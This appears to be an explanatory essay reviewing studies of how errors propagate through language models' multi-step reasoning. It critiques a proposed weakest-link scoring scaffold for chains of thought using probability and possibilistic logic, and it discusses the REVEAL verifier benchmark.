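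Trimming the context helped more. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns, and the model lasted longer with smaller windows. A smaller window contains fewer old mistakes to imitate, but it also contains less text, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from removing the mistakes. Trimming also doesn't correct a wrong sum, because the latest sum stays in the window and the model keeps adding to it.

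The method suits this task because the next sum depends only on the last sum and the new number. In most reasoning, though, an early line may matter much later. If someone trimmed the diagnosis of the online shop to its last two steps, the engineer would read only that the cache is stale and that clearing it is the fix. The engineer would not see the "probably" in step 2, which was the only sign that the diagnosis was a guess.

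Thinking also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without thinking, even the largest models they tested managed no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one uncorrected mistake in about 9,750 steps. Stronger models have since replaced these ones from 2025.

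Adding numbers is very different from the work people give to agents, so Sinha and colleagues looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes in failed runs annotated by another team. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. These figures depend on their judgement of what counts as a repeated mistake, and an agent may repeat a mistake only because it still lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

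### Why errors cluster

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested 12 models on problems that require keeping exact track of a changing state, such as rearranging a row of items by swapping neighbours. The models got the next step wrong 8.9% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 3.1% after a correct one.

Differences in puzzle difficulty could produce this pattern, which looks like self-conditioning, even if no error caused another. Suppose that four-fifths of the puzzles are easy, with a 1% chance of error at every step, one-fifth are hard, with a 12% chance, and the steps within each puzzle are independent. Three-quarters of all wrong steps then come from the hard puzzles, so a step is wrong 9.3% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. The example is invented, but its results are close to the real figures.

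Depth can have the same effect as difficulty. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did worse on deeper puzzles than a constant error rate would predict. They describe its chance of error at step d as roughly

0.02 + 0.001 · d

The horizon would be about 34 steps with a constant 2% error rate, but is about 22 with the increase in error rate. If later steps are more error-prone, a wrong step is more likely to be a late one, so the step after it is also more likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues estimated these rates from how often the model solved puzzles of each depth, rather than measuring them step by step.

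To show that earlier errors cause later ones, researchers have to change the earlier text, as Sinha and colleagues did with their edited histories. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, used the same idea on a task where an early mistake gives no logical reason for a later one. The model rewrites a string of DNA letters by exchanging A with T and C with G, so each letter of the answer depends on only one letter of the question.

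In one experiment, researchers changed correct letters in a model's partial answer to wrong ones, or wrong ones to correct ones, and had the model write the next letter again. Adding mistakes made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting them had a smaller effect in the other direction. The share of mistakes in the whole answer had about twice the effect of the share among the last ten letters. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer itself, but 95% of that drop had occurred by about the 67th letter. The mistakes may have made the model lose its place in the question rather than become more error-prone in general, since it could be keeping its place by matching the question against the letters already written.

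Amit and colleagues also report that in answers where 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. This is again a correlation, and their scoring exaggerates it. They compared answers position by position, so a model that skipped one item could have every later item marked wrong.

Inherited mistakes are easier to demonstrate. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with its thinking mode off. Each answer included a count of the records so far. When the count was not altered, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to the count in one of the model's answers, about a quarter of the way through the ledger. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false count, and its count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval put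 a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs. The model could evidently use a correct count when it was given one, but nothing in the task led it to check the count in its earlier answer.

This experiment also gives a reason to be careful about trimming and padding a context. Irrelevant text inserted before each record made the count wrong in all 20 runs. So did a list of the codes already seen, although it made the model better at recognising repeated records.

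Sometimes a model copies the mistake itself. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports this in agents built on small language models. When a call to an outside tool failed, having the call and its error message in the record made all six models more likely to repeat the call exactly. The model would never have written that call before the failure, but afterwards it reproduced it word for word in 19% of cases. Most of the effect came from having the call in the text, regardless of the content of the message that followed.

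Mistakes in their context also affect larger commercial models, but the evidence is more limited. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved spatial puzzles with and without a wrong answer in an earlier turn. For GPT-4.1, the success rate on a puzzle without the wrong answer did little to predict the success rate with it. The two rates were much more strongly related for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.73. These correlations reflect which puzzles the models still solved, but don't measure how far their accuracy fell.

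Accuracy also varies because some steps are harder than others. Serval's model got worse at spotting repeated records in the second half of the ledger, where its error rate rose from about 0.2% to 1.1% per step. But it missed no more repeats than before when it had seen the record 5 or 40 steps earlier. The additional errors came from repeats of records it had seen further back and from new records it mistook for repeats.

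Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, found errors similarly concentrated in four open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. On a task that required following 50 actions to determine whether a quantity was odd or even, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name. As the researchers made such tasks longer, one or two kinds of error became more common while the rest stayed fairly level. Using a single probability p for every step hides this difference. The chance of success is a product of different probabilities, p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ, and a few weak kinds of step can account for most of the decline, so improving every step equally would be a poor use of effort.

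### Planting an error and letting the model continue

The other assumption behind pⁿ is that a model never recovers from a wrong step. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took correct solutions of at least three steps that the model had written itself, introduced an error into one step of each, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

Suppose that tickets cost 4 euros and Maya buys six with a 50-euro note. The model has correctly written that the tickets cost 24 euros, and the researchers change this to 29. (The example is invented.) Jia and Mu distinguish three outcomes:

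| Outcome | How the model continues | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | "50 − 24 = 26", with no mention of the 29 | Right |
| Self-correction | "Wait, six tickets cost 24 euros, so the change is 26" | Right |
| Propagation | "50 − 29 = 21" | Wrong |

The main experiment produced 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024. The error propagated in 27.8% of them, and in the rest the model still reached the right answer. This suggests that weak steps don't always pass through a chain unchecked, though the rate of propagation depended heavily on the task.

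| Problems | Gemma's normal accuracy | Propagation in Gemma-2-9B | In Llama-3.1-8B | In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BBH (harder reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's propagation rate rose from 3.9% to 40.9% as the tasks got harder. The model seems to have been able to solve easy problems without the altered line, but it depended more on what was already written when the problems were hard.

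Jia and Mu warn against relying on this comparison alone, because they changed numbers in the school mathematics problems but inserted false statements in the others. In a fairer comparison, they changed numbers in both GSM8K and a set of multi-step arithmetic problems from BBH. Propagation rose even more, from 3.9% on GSM8K to 64.5% on the BBH problems. It also ranged from 7.5% to 53.7% across 29 MMLU subjects, all with the same format and kinds of error.

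The figure of 40.9% is probably too high. People who checked a random sample by hand found propagation in 24% of the BBH continuations, while the automatic labels gave 44%. In many of the disputed cases, the scoring program had failed to recognise a right answer. The checkers found propagation in 15% of the MMLU continuations and none of the GSM8K ones, so the order of the three stayed the same. The arithmetic problems have whole-number answers, which are easier to score, but the checkers didn't look at those problems.

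The division between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. Jia and Mu used another language model to classify the continuations that reached the right answer, and it labeled between 4.0% and 89.2% of them as bypass, depending on the wording of its instructions. Human reviewers found that, with the standard instructions, it labeled too many as self-correction. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma often avoided the error, but it is weaker evidence that Gemma detected it.

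On the harder tasks, errors spread much less often in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which was trained on the output of a reasoning model, than in the other two models. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding about thinking. But the results for this model come from only 1,603 continuations, and a filter for longer solutions excluded many of the easier knowledge questions. Jia and Mu tested no model with 70 billion or more parameters.

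Repair is easy to add to the horizon formula. If a wrong step spoils the answer with probability c, each step spoils it with probability (1 − p) · c, and the horizon becomes

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − (1 − p) · c)

With p = 0.99, s = 0.5 and c = 1, this gives the original 69 steps. Setting c to Gemma's 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic gives 107 steps, its 40.9% on BBH gives 169, and its 3.9% on GSM8K gives about 1,780. These figures are only illustrations. They assume that a model handles its own mistakes as it handles planted ones, but a model that had just made a mistake might well repeat it when rechecking. They also use the same p for every task, although models make more mistakes on hard problems. Hard problems therefore shorten the horizon through both more frequent errors and less recovery from them.

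Jia and Mu sometimes planted a wrong answer stated with complete certainty, which comes close to testing whether models treat guesses as facts. Other planted errors ruled out the right answer, reversed a conclusion, drew a misleading analogy or contradicted a premise. On BBH, these five kinds of error all propagated at rates between 32% and 44%, so false confidence made no dramatic difference. None of the planted errors was a hedged guess, but the design would suit the experiment proposed earlier, which plants "probably" in one step and checks whether later steps preserve that uncertainty.

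### Are early or late errors worse?

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, report that later errors do more harm than early ones, even though fewer steps follow them. They changed a number or an arithmetic sign in correct GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B and had the model continue. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Length of solution | Kind of error | Error in step 2 | Error in step 3 | Error in step 4 |
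|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | Changed number | 14.6 | 29.6 | 51.7 |
| 3 steps | Changed sign | 17.9 | 56.8 | – |
| 2 steps | Changed sign | 44.0 | – | – |

They explain this as growing commitment to one line of reasoning. The model can still change course early on, but near the end it continues from whatever step comes next.

The paper's own table suggests a simpler explanation, that the damage depends on whether the model has any work left to do after the error. A changed sign in step 2 lowered the score by 44.0 points when step 2 was the last step, but by only 17.9 when one more step followed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two-step and three-step problems were different. The paper also leaves a conflict unexplained. Its appendix gives losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for changed numbers in steps 2, 3 and 4, which would mean that position hardly mattered for that kind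 of error.

Jia and Mu found that earlier errors propagated more. Propagation was 33.5% when they altered a step a quarter of the way through the solution, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three-quarters. These results don't directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, whose most harmful errors left the model only the answer to state, because even the error at three-quarters left it about a quarter of the solution to write.

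Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, which complicates Jia and Mu's result. Propagation rose from 19.7% with one or two steps remaining to 41.0% with nine or more. Extra steps give the model more chances to repair an error, which should lower propagation, but they also give the error more steps to affect. The long solutions also came disproportionately from tasks on which the model was weak. Jia and Mu conclude that position and the number of remaining steps both matter, but that difficulty matters most.

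*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also reports that early errors do serious harm, in this case to reasoning models. The researchers took the reasoning behind a correct final conclusion, placed it at the start of a new attempt, and in one version changed the conclusion to a wrong one. Accuracy was substantially lower with the wrong conclusion. This is good evidence that a bad start can mislead a reasoning model, but the planted "first step" was a complete solution with a wrong answer, which is unlike an ordinary slip in step 1.

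A stated answer strongly influences the answer a model gives, separately from the steps before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models finished solutions to read and asked for the answer. When Qwen2.5-3B read GSM8K solutions with errors in the last third, its accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. Errors in the first or middle third did not lower its accuracy. The solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", and the errors in the last third changed that line too. When Garcia removed the line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

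In another test, Garcia combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong closing lines. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy.

| | Right closing line | Wrong closing line |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The model mostly repeated the closing line, regardless of the reasoning above it. The graders that approved an invalid solution because it ended in the right answer did something similar.

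Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions don't finish by restating the answer. Their early steps turn the facts of the question into named quantities, and the later steps use those names. Errors in the first third of these solutions reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, from 80% to 3%, while errors in the last third reduced it only to 70%.

| Study | Model | Most harmful position | Work left for the model after the latest error |
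|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Last step of a short solution | Only stating the answer |
| Jia and Mu | Gemma-2-9B | A quarter of the way through | About a quarter of the solution |
| Garcia, with a closing answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Last third | Only stating the answer |
| Garcia, without a closing answer | Phi-3-mini | First third | Working out the answer from the text |

An error does the most harm when the answer depends on it and the model has no reason or opportunity to work out the same thing again. In a short school problem, the most harmful error is usually in the last calculation, but in a long derivation it may be in a definition near the beginning. Someone who can check only a few steps should therefore check the ones the answer depends on most, wherever they appear.

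Larger models are also less likely to follow a stated answer. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B repeated that answer every time. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B only 1% of the time. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, though, even much larger models made more mistakes when their history contained many mistakes, unless they had been trained to think before answering.

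## How much confidence a conclusion can take from its premises

Someone who reads a finished chain of thought usually can't change a step and rerun it. They have to decide how far to trust the last line when some steps are solid and others are shaky. Gilda and Gilda propose a way to calculate this as part of their remedy, the external program that records each claim's status and which other claims it depends on.

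### Gilda and Gilda's scaffold

The model proposes claims in ordinary language. The program gives each claim a score from 0 to 1, called its reliability. It then moves the claim through three phases named after Peirce's kinds of inference, each of which caps the score.

| Phase | What happens | Status afterwards | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abduction | The model proposes a hypothesis | Conjecture | 0.35 |
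| Deduction | The program checks whether the hypothesis contradicts anything already validated | Substantiated | 0.75 |
| Induction | Experiments, benchmarks or human reviewers supply evidence | Corroborated | 1.00 |

In their illustration, a model generates the hypothesis that a search system would find more of the right documents if it could read 32,000 tokens at once instead of 4,000. The deduction phase reveals a conflict with an earlier finding that accuracy on this collection stops improving beyond 16,000 tokens, so the hypothesis is narrowed to questions that require combining several documents. In a test, the accuracy score rises from 0.72 to 0.81 on those questions, with no significant gain on simpler ones. The claim is recorded as corroborated only for the multi-document questions, with a date after which it must be checked again.

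Whoever generates a claim may not promote it to a higher phase. Gilda and Gilda argue that a model checks its own hypothesis with the same biases that produced it. The program enforces this rule rather than relying on the model to obey an instruction.

Within each cap, the score is the lowest of several numbers:

score = min(weakest evidence, weakest dependency, phase cap, formality cap)

Evidence keeps its full value if somebody ran the test and verified the result, but only 60% if the claim's author merely reported the result. An earlier claim that this one relies on loses 0.1 if it comes from a similar context and 0.4 if it comes from a different one. The formality cap runs from 0.70 for anecdotes to 0.99 for formal proofs. Suppose a claim relies on a verified benchmark result worth 0.90 and an earlier claim that scored 0.80 on a similar system, which drops to 0.70 after the 0.1 loss.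 With a formality cap of 0.95 for benchmarks, the score is min(0.90, 0.70, 1.00, 0.95) = 0.70. If the model had only reported running the benchmark, the score would be 60% of 0.90, or 0.54.

This would have helped with the online shop. "Probably the cache" would enter the record with a score of at most 0.35, and the same limit would apply to later steps that depend on it. If the model later dropped the word "probably", the program would still have the score.

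The second cap is harder to defend. The stale cache and the late second copy of the database would both pass the consistency check, so each would be capped at 0.75. If only one of them can be the cause, they can't both have a probability of 0.75. The caps are therefore not probabilities, and Gilda and Gilda describe them as adjustable defaults that they haven't calibrated against real outcomes.

### The weakest-link rule

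The program scores a conclusion using an operator, Γ, that turns the premises' scores into one number. Gilda and Gilda require Γ to have five properties, which they call invariants.

| Invariant | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Idempotence | A single premise keeps its score: Γ([x]) = x |
| Commutativity | The order of the premises makes no difference |
| Locality | Changing a premise affects only the conclusions that depend on it |
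| Weakest link | The result is never higher than the lowest score: Γ(S) ≤ min(S) |
| Monotonicity | Raising a premise's score never lowers the result |

Levenchuk's *First Principles Framework (FPF)* (2026), a framework for engineering and research, uses the same five names in its *Universal Algebra of Aggregation (Γ)*, so the two lists may have a common source.

The weakest-link rule sets only an upper limit on confidence in the conclusion. Gilda and Gilda score the conclusion at exactly the minimum, following possibilistic logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain statements in which each statement has a degree of necessity, meaning how certain it is. *Semantics for Possibilistic Disjunctive Programs* (2011) credits Didier Dubois and Henri Prade with justifying the weakest-link principle in that logic. *The Possibilistic Horn Non-Clausal Knowledge Bases* (2021) gives the main rule of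 inference. From "A or B" with degree α and "not A, or C" with degree β, one may infer "B or C" with degree min(α, β).

Taking the minimum makes sense here because the degrees work like ranks. Suppose an investigator discards every statement ranked below 0.6 and applies ordinary logic to the rest. Any conclusion that follows should get a rank of at least 0.6, however many statements the proof used.

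Probabilities behave differently. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) illustrates this with the lottery paradox. A lottery has a million tickets and one winner. "Ticket 1 won't win" has a probability of 0.999999, as does the same statement about every other ticket. Together, these statements entail that no ticket will win, which is false, even though the lowest probability among them is 0.999999.

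Possibilistic logic avoids this result. "No ticket will win" has a necessity of 0, so under the minimum rule at least one of the million premises must have a necessity of 0 too. Since the tickets are all alike, every premise must. A necessity of 0 means only that a statement isn't certain to any degree, so even a very probable statement can have it. This is partly why the minimum rule is safe in possibilistic logic. Gilda and Gilda's scaffold loses this protection if people fill it with benchmark scores and reviewers' estimates, which are much closer to probabilities.

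### Four numbers for one argument

Gilda and Gilda illustrate the rule with an argument about Python, a programming language whose global interpreter lock (GIL) lets only one thread of a program run Python code at a time.

| Step | Claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The GIL prevents true parallelism | 0.95 |
| S2 | Therefore, tasks limited by processor speed can't benefit from threads | 0.85 |
| S3 | Therefore, all Python programs should use several processes | 0.40 |

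S3 is too general because many programs spend most of their time waiting for a disk or a network. Gilda and Gilda compare the minimum with the mean. Two more numbers are useful if we treat the scores as probabilities.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.40) / 3 | 0.733 |
| Minimum | min(0.95, 0.85, 0.40) | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.40 | 0.323 |
| Lowest possible probability that all three hold | 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.40 − 2 | 0.20 |

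The last figure can be derived by counting outcomes in 100 equally likely situations. S1 fails in 5 of them, S2 in 15 and S3 in 60. If no two steps fail in the same situation, 80 situations contain a failure and all three steps hold in the other 20. If the failures overlap as much as possible, S1 and S2 fail only in situations where S3 also fails, so all three steps hold in 40.

The same reasoning works for any n claims with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. They can't all hold more often than the least probable one does, which gives the upper bound min p. The probability that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of failing, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ) = n − Σp. Subtracting this from 1 gives Σp − (n − 1), and since a probability can't be negative,

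max(0, Σp − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min p

Edgington illustrates the two-claim case with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. If both lie lengthwise in the box, they overlap by at least 0.7 and at most 0.8.

The mean of 0.733 is outside the range from 0.20 to 0.40, so Gilda and Gilda are right to reject it as a score for the whole argument. The minimum score, 0.40, is the highest value in the range, and it is correct only if S3 fails whenever S1 or S2 fails.

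The product is exact if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps being right, because

P(S1, S2 and S3) = P(S1) · P(S2 | S1) · P(S3 | S1 and S2)

The chain rule, which gives the probability of a text as a product over its tokens, also gives the probability that every step is right, and it doesn't assume that the steps are independent. If S1 has a 0.95 probability of being right, S2 has a 0.85 probability given that S1 is right, and S3 has a 0.40 probability given that both are, then the probability that all three are right is exactly 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.323. If the figures are instead each step's overall probability of being right, the product is exact when the steps are independent. Otherwise, the probability that all three are right could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40.

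Judging whether each step follows from the previous ones means estimating a conditional probability, so multiplying these probabilities is the natural choice for a chain of thought. Gilda and Gilda don't specify which kind of figure they use. They call S2 a valid deduction from S1, but Edgington points out that a conclusion that validly follows from one premise can't be less probable than that premise. If the deduction is valid, S2 should therefore score at least 0.95. Its score of 0.85 makes sense if S2 also needs an unstated premise, for example that the task doesn't use library code that releases the lock while calculating.

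The example also makes the minimum seem better at detecting weak conclusions than it is. The minimum is low only because somebody had already judged S3, the conclusion, to be weak. The premises alone have a minimum of 0.85. Gilda and Gilda's conference poster, *Your reasoning chain has a ceiling* (2026), gives a clearer example, in which the premises "all metals conduct electricity" (0.95) and "iron is a metal" (0.90) are used to conclude that all iron tools are safe to touch (0.30). The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, but a program that used only the premises' scores would give it 0.90. The weakest-link rule applies to valid inferences, so someone still has to check that the inference is valid.

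### Ten steps at 0.95

The minimum also doesn't depend on the number of steps. Suppose each step has a 0.95 probability of being right, given that the earlier ones are.

| Steps | Minimum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The product is the pⁿ from the familiar argument about long chains, with no allowance for repair. Gilda and Gilda write that the weakest-link rule stops inconsistencies from accumulating over many steps, but a score of 0.95 for a fifty-step argument hides the accumulation. The minimum is good at exposing one bad step among good ones, but when every step in a long derivation is slightly doubtful, it is misleadingly high, as the mean is.

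A confidence of 0.60 also obeys the rule, because it is below 0.95. The mistake is treating the upper limit as the score. A program could instead report both the weakest step and the product, so that the reader can see whether the doubt is concentrated in one step or spread across several.

### True conclusions from doubtful premises

All these figures concern whether the steps are correct, but a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. Suppose someone is 40% sure that a shape is a square and infers that it has four sides. The inference is valid, but the shape might be some other rectangle, so the probability that it has four sides may be much higher than 40%.

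If q is the probability that all the premises of a valid argument hold, and b is the probability that the conclusion is true when they don't, then

P(conclusion) = q + (1 − q) · b

With q = 0.40 and b = 0.5, the conclusion has a probability of 0.70. Gilda and Gilda's rule that a conclusion can't be more reliable than its weakest premise is reasonable as a limit on how much support this argument gives, but it would be false if "reliable" meant "probable". A score of 0.40 then means that the argument doesn't establish the conclusion. A reader who took it to mean that the conclusion is probably false would often be wrong. Gemma, for example, still reached the right answer after most of the errors that Jia and Mu planted.

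According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (1 minus its probability) can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. For example, if a valid argument has two premises that are each 99% probable, its conclusion must be at least 98% probable. This is the lower bound derived above, applied to the conclusion.

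Ernest Adams later improved the limit for arguments that don't need all their premises. A concrete version of the encyclopedia's abstract example might involve an investigator who wants to show that Dana was at the office and could get in.

| Premise | Probability | Uncertainty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana was at the office | 10/11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Dana had a key | 9/11 | 2/11 | 1/2 |
| Dana knew the door code | 9/11 | 2/11 | 1/2 |
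| It was raining | 7/11 | 4/11 | 0 |

The four uncertainties add up to 9/11, so on Suppes's limit the conclusion could have a probability as low as 2/11. But the argument doesn't need the premise about the rain, and it needs only one of the premises about the key and the code. Adams therefore weights each premise's uncertainty by 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains the premise and breaks the argument only if the whole set is removed. Removing the first premise alone breaks the argument, so its weight is 1. The key and code premises have to be removed together, so each has a weight of 1/2. The rain premise belongs to no such set, so its weight is 0. The weighted sum is 1/11 + 1/11 + 1/11 = 3/11, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 8/11.

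The minimum of the four premises is only 7/11. Gilda and Gilda could reply that the rain doesn't belong in the argument, and their locality invariant would exclude it. But chains of thought contain many steps that the answer doesn't need, so a program that takes the minimum over the whole chain will sometimes give a sound argument a low score because of an irrelevant step. To avoid this, the program first has to work out which steps the conclusion depends on.

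### Separate lines of evidence

A chain needs all its links, but separate lines of evidence can support a conclusion individually. Suppose that an engineer has two valid arguments that a server is running, one from a colleague's phone call and the other from a customer's receipt. The premises of each argument have a probability of 0.8, independently of the other's. The conclusion is true if either set of premises holds, so its probability is at least

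1 − (1 − 0.8) · (1 − 0.8) = 0.96

Taking the minimum would leave the score at 0.8, while multiplying would reduce it to 0.64, as though the receipt were evidence against the phone call. Multiplying suits independent premises that must all hold, but here only one argument has to work, so Gilda and Gilda's recommendation to multiply for "independent evidence" doesn't fit this case.

Their basic formula is worse, because it takes the minimum over all the evidence for a claim. If the engineer finds a third, independent argument whose premises have a probability of 0.5, the probability that the server is running rises to at least 0.98, but the score falls from 0.8 to 0.5. An engineer using this program would get a higher score by leaving weak supporting evidence out of the record. Possibilistic logic avoids this problem with its "Max-Necessity" rule, which keeps the higher degree when a statement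 has two derivations, so adding a weaker argument leaves the degree unchanged.

Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that taking a single minimum over different kinds of evidence is unsound. They offer a version that first combines evidence of the same kind, then takes the minimum across kinds. If code doesn't compile, good reviews can't make up for that. The program combines the reviews themselves using the "probabilistic sum", a + b − ab, which gave 0.96 above, so two reviews worth 0.6 each count as 0.84.

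This is a sensible repair, but 0.84 is higher than either review's score, so it breaks the weakest-link rule among the reviews. Gilda and Gilda still say the arrangement preserves the rule. They also hope for a future operator that satisfies all five invariants and lets independent evidence accumulate. No operator can do both if its inputs are the pieces of evidence, because the fourth invariant caps the result at the lowest input.

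### Do the invariants single out the minimum?

Gilda and Gilda defend the minimum with what they call four independent lines of support: a uniqueness theorem, possibilistic logic, their list of invariants and a measurement on language models.

The uniqueness theorem concerns t-norms. These are ways of combining two scores that don't depend on order or grouping, never fall when a score rises, and leave x unchanged when the other score is 1. The minimum is the only t-norm for which Γ(x, x) = x. The proof is short. If x is the smaller of two scores x and y, then

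x = Γ(x, x) ≤ Γ(x, y) ≤ Γ(x, 1) = x

so Γ(x, y) must equal x.

The idempotence in Gilda and Gilda's list is a different condition, which requires only that a single premise keep its score. The product satisfies all five invariants, including this one, so they permit both 0.40 and 0.323 in the Python example. Gilda and Gilda partly concede this when they call the minimum one valid choice, although they claim in their poster to prove that it is the only one.

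Ruling out the product requires the stronger condition Γ(x, x) = x, which means that two premises at 0.95 are together as good as one. This condition also implies that ten steps at 0.95 score 0.95. The theorem is correct, but it assumes the point in dispute, so it can't justify the minimum to someone who doubts it because of how it scores long chains.

Gilda and Gilda also misdescribe the mean, which they say violates both idempotence and the weakest-link rule. It violates only the weakest-link rule, for example by giving 0.6 for premises at 0.9 and 0.3. It is idempotent in both senses, because the mean of a single number is that number, and so is the mean of two equal numbers. They also object that the mean makes three weak premises at 0.4 look as good as one experiment at 0.4, but the minimum does the same.

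The minimum doesn't detect contradictions either. Gilda and Gilda imagine a model that relies on a premise scored 0.9 and later on a contradictory one scored 0.3. They argue that the minimum, 0.3, is a sign of inconsistency, but two compatible premises with these scores would have the same minimum. The lower bound is more informative. If the scores were correct probabilities, both premises would be true at least 20% of the time (0.9 + 0.3 − 1). Contradictory premises can't both be true, so at least one of the scores must be wrong.

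Possibilistic logic supports using the minimum confidence among the premises, but only when degrees of confidence behave like ranks. The invariants add little support because they list the weakest-link rule as a requirement without deriving it. The remaining possible support is the measurement.

### What REVEAL measured

Gilda and Gilda cite *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) as empirical confirmation that a language model's chain of reasoning is no more reliable than its weakest step. But the paper introduces REVEAL, a benchmark for testing verifiers, the programs that judge whether reasoning is correct, though its title sounds like the finding they cite it for.

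REVEAL's main set contains 1,002 chains of thought, totalling 3,360 steps, written by three older models in answer to 704 questions. People labelled each step, usually with five annotators per label. They judged whether Wikipedia paragraphs supported each factual step, and whether each inference followed from the question and the earlier steps, assuming any facts in them were correct. For example, one chain gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and infers that Texas has more people. The inference counts as correct even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

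Jacovi and colleagues count a chain as correct if every relevant step is correct. This is a definition, so no result in the benchmark could have contradicted it. They didn't measure how the reliability of the weakest step relates to the reliability of the conclusion, and they stress that an answer can be right even if the reasoning is wrong. Their labels also couldn't be used to show that taking the minimum of the step scores is better than multiplying them, because when every step scores either 1 or 0, both methods give 1 if all the steps are right and 0 otherwise.

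In the benchmark, people judged 87.5% of the inferences correct but found full support for only 43.8% of the factual steps. Only 200 of the 1,002 chains passed on every step. That figure understates the models' accuracy, because a true statement failed if the retrieved paragraphs didn't support it. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 unsupported steps more closely and found that 21 were true.

They also compared two ways of using a language model as a verifier. In one, the model judged the whole chain at once. In the other, it judged each step separately, and a program rejected the chain if any step failed. The scores below, out of 100, average the verifier's performance on correct and incorrect chains.

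| Verifier | Judging the whole chain | Judging each step |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 61.9 | 76.4 |

This supports a different part of Gilda and Gilda's proposal, recording the status of each claim separately. Almost all of the gain came from catching incorrect chains, which made up about 80% of the test. The verifiers remained poor at recognising correct chains. They also tended to accept faulty inferences, and a faulty step can't lower the minimum score if the verifier has scored it highly.

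### Faithfulness as a cap

Gilda and Gilda suggest a further limit on evidence that a language model writes. They cite a 2025 report from Anthropic as finding that chains of thought are faithful to the model's actual computation 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. They then combine the higher figure with the formality cap for structured arguments:

min(0.85, 0.39) = 0.39

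This calculation compares two different properties. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer, while reliability is supposed to be whether the claim deserves belief. A pupil who copies a correct proof and pretends to have discovered it gives an unfaithful account, but the proof is still correct. Another pupil might honestly report having guessed, which is a faithful account of an unreliable answer. A cap of 0.39 would also be far too low for some tasks, such as the long additions that GPT-5 did with very few mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

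Low faithfulness is a good reason not to infer that a model had good grounds just because its chain of reasoning sounds confident. But putting an upper limit on the reliability of its claims requires measuring how often claims of that kind are true.

### What the 116 tests check

Gilda and Gilda ran 116 tests on their program. A hundred are property-based tests, in which a programmer states a property, such as "the result never exceeds the lowest input", and the computer searches for a violation among more than 100,000 randomly generated cases. The other 16 are fuzz tests, which feed the program altered and extreme inputs to see whether it fails. The largest group, 57 tests, covers score calculation. Others check that claims can't skip a phase or that a weak premise lowers the score of everything built on it.

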